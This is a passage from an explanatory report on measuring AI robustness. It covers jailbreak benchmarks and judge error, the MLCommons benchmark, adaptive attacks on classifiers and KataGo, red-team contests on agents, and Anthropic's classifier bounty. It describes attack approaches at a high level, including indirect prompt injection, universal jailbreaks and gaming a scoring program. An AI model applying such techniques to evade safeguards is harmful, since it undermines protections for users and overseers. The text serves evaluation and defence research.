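Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that those about adult content included a question about using adult dating apps successfully and another about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. No reasonable reading of the policies forbids answering either. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Several only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material,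 so it could say yes without writing any. Yet Chu's team had singled out political activities as the category where jailbreaks worked best on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban.

Comparisons between categories have a further problem, even if every request is truly harmful. Nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests, so a higher success rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that attacks had easier requests to work with in that category. The comparison would make sense if the requests were samples of what real users ask in each category.

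### Mistakes by the judge

Let a be the true share of attacks that succeed. A judge recognises some fraction of the real successes, called the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags some fraction of the failures, called the false positive rate (FPR). Real successes make up a share a of all the attacks and failures make up 1 − a, so the average score a tester will get is

E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

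Now take two equally vulnerable systems, A and B, with a = 0.5. Out of 100 attacks on each, 50 succeed and 50 fail.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Successes correctly flagged | 38 | 45 |
| Failures wrongly flagged | 8 | 15 |
| Attack success rate reported | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, so a tester who checks only its accuracy will see no problem. But it tends to miss successful attacks on system A and to count failed attacks on system B as successes. This makes system B look much less safe than system A, and testing more requests would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

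Judges behave differently from one system to another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order.

The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attack methods on three small open-weight models with 50 requests. One judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that standard, one family of attacks had a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. Another judge, a language model following written scoring instructions, gave the same family a rate of 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing or helping.

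Repeated tries make false alarms much more likely, because the judge can make a mistake each time. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, the formula for repeated attacks gives a 39.5% chance of at least one false success in 50 harmless answers to the same request. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unmodified requests 100 times each to Llama 2 7B chat. The share with at least one success was 100% according to the refusal-phrase check, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to the language model. One author's informal reading put it at about 42%, which is still a large increase, since the model refused every request when asked once. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. The 83% that Chouldechova's team got from plain resampling may be too high for the same reason, since higher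 temperatures tend to produce more incoherent text.

A language model used as a judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they turned off the randomness in the judge. Turning it off makes the result repeatable, but the judge can still make the same mistake every time.

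*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found they did only slightly better than chance on average. Their accuracy varied with both the attack and the model under attack. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them made the same mistake. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The title overstates the result, though, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The labellers also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a tester who cares about usable instructions would have labelled some answers differently.

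If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For both systems in the table, this gives the correct value, 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the error rates estimated from answers that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it works badly with a poor judge, because the denominator is then close to zero. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, for example, an error of two percentage points in the measured score becomes 20 points in the corrected one. Reusing the same error rates for a new model also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack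 method.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, tried to put much of this into practice in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight open-weight systems, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger. The team chose popular models based on recent downloads, with at most one per company in each size group.

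The benchmark's explicit threat model is an attacker who has black-box access and can send a single text prompt. The attacker's goals are 264 harmful requests, called seed prompts, with 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. For most hazards, an answer counts as unsafe if it treats the harmful act as acceptable or gives information that materially helps someone carry it out.

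The team chose the seed prompts by filtering about 12,000 candidate requests rather than sampling at random. It ran the candidates through 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. From these it took the 75 per hazard that the most systems had handled safely, and two reviewers chose the final 24. The selected requests are clearly capable of producing harm, but most systems refuse them, so a test can show whether a jailbreak turns a safe response into an unsafe one.

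Each system received every seed prompt as written and also in versions altered by known jailbreaks. The difference is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

This is a better baseline than many jailbreak papers use, because the plain and altered requests have the same goals and the same judge grades the answers to both. The team built twelve attacks but analysed only eleven, because the judge couldn't properly handle the answers to one of them. Overall, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points.

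| Hazard | Gap (points) | Unsafe, plain request (%) | Unsafe, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
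| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

The systems refused plain requests most often when they involved violent crime or weapons, and these hazards had the largest gaps between results with and without a jailbreak. Under attack, the differences between hazards mostly disappeared. Maple and colleagues explain that a jailbreak has more refusals to overturn where systems normally refuse most.

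The gap varied widely around the overall average. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged about zero. Three systems is a small sample, and one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, may look worse than it should because the team used nearly the same model to generate the prompts for one attack and to choose settings for the attacks generally.

Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused. They may also have failed to understand some of the altered requests, in which case a more capable successor could be more vulnerable. Or the judge may have failed to mark some harmful answers as unsafe because it didn't understand them. The results don't show which of these happened.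 A system that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak would also refuse harmless requests written in the same style, and the team says it may test for this.

Judge error alone doesn't easily explain a negative gap. If the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. For any judge better than chance, this can shrink the gap but can't change its sign. The sign can change only if the error rates differ between plain and attacked requests. They may well differ, because answers to jailbreaks are often in unusual formats that are harder for both people and programs to assess.

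Compared with human labels, the judge's published error rates were 16.4% of unsafe answers missed and 37.9% of safe answers wrongly flagged. These rates can't be right for the benchmark's own answers, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would give even a perfectly safe system a score of about 37.9%, and the overall score under attack was only 18.65%. Putting the published rates into the correction formula gives an impossible true rate of minus 42%. This is probably because the labelled answers were harder to judge than the benchmark's answers as a whole. They came from only 15 seed prompts, and after nine people had labelled the first 40, a single person labelled the other 819.

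Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the headline result. Maple and colleagues say that the absolute rates aren't precise, but argue that the judge is stable enough to compare systems, since part of its error affects all of them equally. That is reasonable for large differences, such as a gap of 21 points versus a gap near zero. It is much less convincing for systems a few points apart, because the error may vary with the system, as it does in the example of systems A and B.

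The result also can't show whether models have become safer. The gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark to 7.57, but the earlier version used different systems, seed prompts, attacks and judging, so the comparison fails the test of conceptual coherence.

### What known attacks leave untested

The 18.65% is an average over single answers, so it isn't the success rate of an attacker who can try all eleven attacks on the same request. If the attacks succeeded independently, at least one would work about 90% of the time. They surely aren't independent, since some requests are harder than others, so the true figure is probably lower, though it could still be far above 18.65%. The most effective category of attack averaged 35.7% on its own, while several others averaged between 12% and 15%.

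All the attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. MLCommons keeps the exact list private, but developers can read the same literature and train their models to resist the attacks in it. A low score may therefore mean that a system resists familiar attacks, but it is weak evidence about new attacks or ones tailored to that system's defences.

The benchmark also leaves out multi-turn conversations, images, and agents that use tools. It includes no closed commercial systems, which often have separate filters around the model. The threat model excludes any changes to the model itself, although an attacker could retrain any of these open-weight systems to stop refusing.

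## Testing against people and programs that adapt

Benchmarks built from known jailbreaks, such as the MLCommons one, use attacks that don't change in response to the defence. A defence can block all of them and still fail against a new one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies a particular defence and designs the attack to get past it. Researchers have used adaptive attacks to break many defences that had looked strong in earlier tests.

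### Image classifiers

An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a photograph normally uses the gradient, which shows how slightly changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. A program adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, sometimes thousands of times, while keeping the total change too small for a person to notice.

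*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences against pictures that fool image classifiers. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted all nine that year, and their designers claimed they resisted attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, for example by adding random noise or a processing step with no usable gradient. This stops the usual attack program from finding pictures that fool the classifier, but those pictures still exist.

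Athalye and colleagues attacked the seven defences by approximating the missing gradients. They kept to each designer's rules about what the attacker could do, and they defeated six defences completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 9% or less for the six and to 55% for the seventh. The two defences that didn't spoil the gradient both used adversarial training, which means training a classifier on doctored pictures until it labels them correctly. The better of the two still got 47% of the pictures right, and the attacks didn't contradict its designers' claims.

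Test results can show signs of spoiled gradients. A white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of a system, can do everything that a black-box attacker without that knowledge can, so if a black-box attack does better, the testers must have carried out the white-box attack badly. Every attack should also succeed if the attacker may change a picture without limit, so a failure there is another sign. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs and warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks and still seem strong only because of a spoiled gradient.

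Almost no designers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one. Most gave no protection, because the attacks reduced their accuracy to the level of a baseline classifier.

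The original testers knew they should adapt their attacks, but many reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Others set the attack program to maximise a score that didn't correspond to fooling the classifier, so even a perfect search could have failed. Some defences had many parts but only one or two that mattered, and the testers didn't concentrate on those. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only well-known tools.

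Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but they chose them for variety rather than at random, so the result doesn't estimate how many published defences would fail. They reported on every defence they chose, so they didn't leave out any that withstood attack. They also contacted all the designers before publishing. All but one team replied, and those that did accepted that the attacks worked.

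Designers can easily miss attacks on their own work. A designer who thinks of a way past a defence will normally fix the defence before publishing, so the paper contains only attacks that the designer has already dealt with. An attacker needs just one that the designer hasn't thought of. This has also happened with language models, where *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

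### Beating a superhuman Go program

These systems may have failed under attack because they weren't very good to begin with. Image classifiers make many mistakes even without an attacker. Attacking programs that play the board game Go is one way to test this explanation, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any person.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and wins by controlling more of the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

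Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, because it is trained entirely to beat an opponent and an attacker can only make legal moves.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary began by playing at random and faced early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones. Only the adversary learned from these games, because KataGo's parameters were frozen. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not read the parameters, which makes this a grey-box attack.

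Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules put the adversary ahead. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired version of KataGo, and it found a completely different way to win. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 95.7% against the repaired version. Even at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

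The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the team. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

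The adversary did poorly against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People who understood its strategy could make it work against both. A weakness that takes a lot of computing to find can therefore take little to exploit, and the people exploiting it don't need the access that the finder had.

### How a superhuman player can have such a gap

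A win rate measures how well a program does in the positions that usually arise. If dangerous rings are rare in ordinary games, KataGo can lose every time one appears and still have an excellent win rate. But an opponent who knows about rings can bring one about in every game, just as a user who knows a rare prompt that makes a chatbot fail can enter it every time.

Self-play does little to correct this. If neither copy of the program tends to build rings and attack them, the training games contain few examples, and misjudging a ring rarely affects the result. Mathematicians have proved that an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical training only approximates that ideal. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this gap before.

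Ratings also depend on being able to rank players by strength. These players can't be ranked that way, because amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which means beating strong opponents, from perfect play, which means choosing an optimal move in every legal position. The study tests programs, trained by the same general method as KataGo, in two games simpler than Go, Connect Four and Chomp, where an exact solver can check each move. A program may win most of its games and still make moves that aren't optimal. Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, too many for this kind of check, but training an adversary can still find some of a Go program's mistakes.

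### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still using rings but in a slightly different way.

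*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three kinds of repair. Each row of the table gives the win rate of an opponent trained against the repaired program.

| Repair | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
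| Training on attack positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on attack positions continued the developers' own approach for longer. The opponent that won 91% of its games used a new trick, unrelated to rings, that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Training that opponent took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. The 65% win rate came from another ring attack, which became weaker when KataGo searched more. It won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. By May a further ring attack was winning 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

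Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which an opponent learned to beat the latest version of KataGo and KataGo then trained against that opponent. By the end, KataGo won almost every game against the opponents from earlier rounds when it used at least 16 visits. A new opponent trained against the final version still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate opponent, which had not trained against the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with under 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, though, so the nine rounds did provide some protection.

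Tseng and colleagues tested an explanation for the weakness by changing the network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and its developer had suggested that this leads it to misjudge the safety of large groups. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played as well as top professionals, but ring attacks still beat it, so the older type of network can't be the whole cause. They now suspect self-play, though they can't rule out a problem with deep learning in general.

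The ring attacks look much alike to a person, and an experienced player can easily teach a novice to stop them. But KataGo's training against one version didn't carry over to the next. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single fixed attack takes little compute, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect the program against new ones. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while attackers are still probing it.

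It is hard to know how far these results apply outside Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The attacker could also play unlimited games against a frozen copy of its target, which is a fair approximation of an attack on an open-weight system. A company that runs a model on its own servers, however, can watch for users who probe it thousands of times and change the model before they succeed. Still, the results are strong evidence against the idea that AI systems will become hard to exploit simply by becoming very good at their tasks.

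### How human red teamers work

KataGo's opponents were mostly programs. People have done much of the searching for weak points in language models, because anyone who can write a sentence can try.

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 of these people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers approached the most active posters in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Only four of the twelve women and other non-male practitioners they approached agreed to take part.

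The interviewees had no common name for what they did. Six mentioned "prompt engineering" and four "red teaming", while individuals offered "alchemy" and "spellcasting". One described it as "hacking at something with a machete". The researchers concluded that red teaming a language model means looking for its limits by hand, without malice and as part of a group effort. It also involves an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together and see what happens without a theory of why it works. Curiosity and fun were major motives.

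Some of these traits partly reflect whom the researchers chose to interview. They recruited people who published their jailbreaks openly, and they note that interviewees were unlikely to confess to crimes. They were also specifically interested in prompts written by hand. So the study describes a community of hobbyists and professionals at one moment, and it can't show how criminals or intelligence agencies search for weaknesses.

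The most important finding for testing is that the interviewees worked as a group. They collected, altered and passed on each other's prompts, and were careful to give credit. A tester working alone for an afternoon gets none of this help. The time the first person needed to find a jailbreak is also a poor predictor of how long the hundredth person will take, because the hundredth can start from a published example.

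### A contest to break AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 AI models for a share of $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the contest with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants attacked the models in 44 simulated workplaces, without knowing which model was which. One goal was to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. An automated judge gave the first verdict on each attack, and government experts could review it if a contestant appealed.

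The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed on every type of target behaviour. The paper's overall success rate is 12.7%, presumably because it counts user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Attackers who typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those who hid instructions in material it would read succeeded in 27.1%.

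Contests also make comparisons between models less reliable than they look. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after contestants had practised on the other models, so the researchers warn that the success rate of attacks on it may be too high. The 62,000 successes certainly include repeated uses of the same weaknesses. Prizes rewarded speed and the number of successes as well as first breaks, so repeating a trick that already worked could pay better than looking for a new one.

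The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the contest. When they tried one attack per goal, they succeeded on 20% to 60% of the goals, depending on the model. With ten attacks per goal, they succeeded on nearly all of the goals for most models. The results show that different companies' models share weaknesses. Attacks that beat the most resistant models were especially likely to work on others. These rates don't estimate a new attacker's chances of success, because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked.

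OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but as in Go, its greater ability brought little extra protection against attack.

A later contest was harder because attackers had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user. He and Zharmagambetov (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 contestants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate was 3.2%, close to the 3.4% of the year before, but the goals, the models and the definition of success had all changed, so the two rates don't show whether security improved.

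### Anthropic's bounty and public trial

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws. Anthropic used one to test a pair of filters for its model Claude, one for what users send and one for what the model writes. The company wanted to find universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. It reasoned that a non-expert would need detailed and dependable help with nearly all of the many steps in making a chemical or biological weapon.

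*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied to take part and the company invited 405, chosen partly for their experience and ethical conduct. About 183 took an active part. They tried to get ten forbidden questions answered, and a jailbreak could earn up to $15,000. The researchers estimated the total effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours participants reported. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and it may be too high if participants exaggerated their hours.

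The participants sent in 113 reports. No participant got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unprotected model's, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across several reports.

This is a good result for the filters, but they also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, far too much for a product that people want to use. A filter that blocked everything would have passed the test perfectly. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and stopped over 95% of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, that set of attacks was fixed, and the bounty's participants had attacked the earlier filters, not this version.

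Participants also exploited the scoring program, which awarded points for each expected piece of technical information. The best reports did well mostly this way, by asking milder versions of the questions or getting very long answers that happened to contain enough of the right terms. One report seemed to be a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. The error didn't count against the filters, but finding it was useful because an outsider doesn't care whether the failure is in the filter or in the surrounding software.

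The programmer Simon Willison objected on his weblog to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The company did pay for partial successes, and the bounty cost it $95,000 in total. But his objection still applies to the headline "No universal jailbreak", because a great deal of harmful information could get out without one. One question was successfully answered in more than 30 reports at the half-detail standard.

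Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports a later public trial that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and used eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants and roughly 3,700 hours of effort. The same number of people passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who tried but failed it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case, and the four shared $55,000.

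The two exercises may look like a success and a failure, but the difference between them could easily be luck. In the trial, one participant in 339 found a universal jailbreak. If each of the bounty's 183 active participants had had the same chance, the probability that all of them would miss is

(1 − 1/339)<sup>183</sup> ≈ 0.58

Counting hours gives a similar answer. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The bounty result is therefore weak evidence that its filters were stronger than the trial's, although they blocked far more.

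Anthropic reasonably argues that the trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated suspicious users and updated the filters. But a real attacker has more than a week, and could keep a successful jailbreak secret instead of claiming a prize.

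The company continued its bounties in May 2025 with an invitation-only programme covering the filters on Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks related to biological threats that people find on public forums, which helps because a bounty reaches only those who apply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the original filters, whose testers included bounty hunters, the UK and US government institutes and FAR.AI.

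### How much effort it takes

If skilled people can eventually break every system, the time they need is a better measure of a system's resistance than whether they succeed. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at AISI, reported that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He also reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and that scores on ability tests explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance. He credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards rather than to more intelligent models.

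The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The increase is large, but seven hours is still one working day. It is also only the time needed to find a jailbreak, which somebody else may then be able to copy in a minute.

Luck affects these times as well. Suppose a tester is equally likely to succeed in any given minute, however long they have been trying, and breaks each of two equally strong systems once. The second system will take at least three times as long as the first in a quarter of cases, and at least 40 times as long in only about 2.4%. A single comparison can therefore support a claim that one system is stronger if the times differ 40-fold, but hardly if they differ threefold.

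How much an hour of testing reveals also depends on the tester. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on the company's original contest site was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. A thousand hours from novices may reveal less than ten from that lawyer. Testers also get better with practice, so the time they take to break a later model can understate how much the defences have improved.

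Fewer people are able and willing to test AI systems than in September 2024, according to Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, because models have become much more robust and attacks on agents need more technical skill. In the company's first competition, held that month, contestants broke some Chinese open models within minutes and could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. A prize may now go unclaimed because the system is strong or because the people who could have won it were busy elsewhere. Gray Swan has responded with beginners' courses and, in October 2026, a contest worth $300,000. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance through which Microsoft is recruiting universities and regional experts.

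The size and terms of a prize affect how hard people try. In Anthropic's bounty, an answer qualified for payment once it had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so participants had little reason to look for a better one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks. In the public trial, the company announced cash prizes only on the third day, so it is unclear whether the successes on the last two days came from the money or from the extra time. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak, or sell it to a criminal, may also consider $15,000 too little to disclose it.

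A figure for effort needs the same details as an attack success rate: who searched, what access and feedback they had, what reward they were offered, and what counted as success. A claim of "thousands of hours of red teaming" that omits these details mainly shows that a company spent money on testing. When the details are included, effort is probably the most useful single number for comparing defences that all eventually break.

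### When AI agents search for attacks

Hours of human work may soon be the wrong unit for measuring the effort an attack takes. Tseng and colleagues already measure the strength of a Go program partly by the computing power needed to train an opponent that beats it. People designed the training method that found the ring attack, but they didn't think up the attack themselves, and years of human play hadn't revealed it.

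In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which two of the same researchers helped to build, tested whether language models could do that analysis. It gave models the code of published defences for image classifiers and left them to break the defences on their own. The agent that did best on defences resembling homework exercises broke 75% of them, but only 13% of the real defences. Another agent, using a stronger model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Results on the exercises were therefore a poor guide to results on researchers' actual code.

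Those figures describe models from early 2025. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents doing research on their own discovered new algorithms for attacking language models, and that these outperformed the best existing ones. Gray Swan's latest contest rules now require a human to direct every agent, and the company bars contestants who ignore an agent that does something it shouldn't.

Automated search makes it less reassuring when human testers find no weaknesses, since an attacker with a lot of computing power can keep trying long after a contest ends. Automated search can also help defenders. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to produce attacks for training their filters. In the nine rounds of attack and repair on KataGo, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so a more efficient search would let defenders train against many more. They would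 still need different kinds of attacks, because training KataGo on one ring attack after another never taught it to handle rings in general.

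## Showing what a system can and cannot do

A chatbot that fails to solve a certain crossword 100 times in a row may still be able to solve it. By the rule of three, it probably succeeds on fewer than 3% of tries when given the same request under the same conditions. A clearer request, a dictionary or an extra hour of computing might let it finish the crossword every time. Someone who says that a system cannot do a task is therefore describing past tests and also predicting the results of tests that nobody has run.

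### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists use "competence" for what someone knows or can do, and "performance" for what they actually do on a given occasion. A singer with a sore throat performs badly but still knows the song. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that research comparing people with machines has neglected this distinction. A machine may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because some superficial obstacle keeps it from showing the ability, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

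Firestone's remedy is to put people and machines under similar constraints. For example, an image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say "a smudge that looks a bit like a crab". The classifier's answer, "crab", seems foolish in comparison, but a person who had to choose from the same list might also pick "crab".

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar principle to a benchmark of easy questions. The models had no tools, so the people who tried the questions got pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but no calculator or web search. On 315 candidate questions, a single person was right 80.3% of the time. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty. If a chatbot had made this mistake, someone would probably have cited it as proof that AI can't reason. *The Comparative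 Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence.

### Missing an ability, or imagining one

Testers can elicit more of a model's ability by improving the prompt, adding tools, allowing more computation or training the model further. If they do too little of this, they will mistake poor performance for a lack of ability.

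Testing a system at the wrong setting can greatly understate what it can do. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon at two levels of reasoning effort, which is roughly how much the model works through a problem before it answers. On questions about maths and following rules, a strict score that requires repeated success rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. A tester who used only the low setting would have reported a weakness that the high setting removes. On questions about pictures, the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. This small gain is better evidence of a real gap in ability, though a tool for enlarging parts of the picture might still close it.

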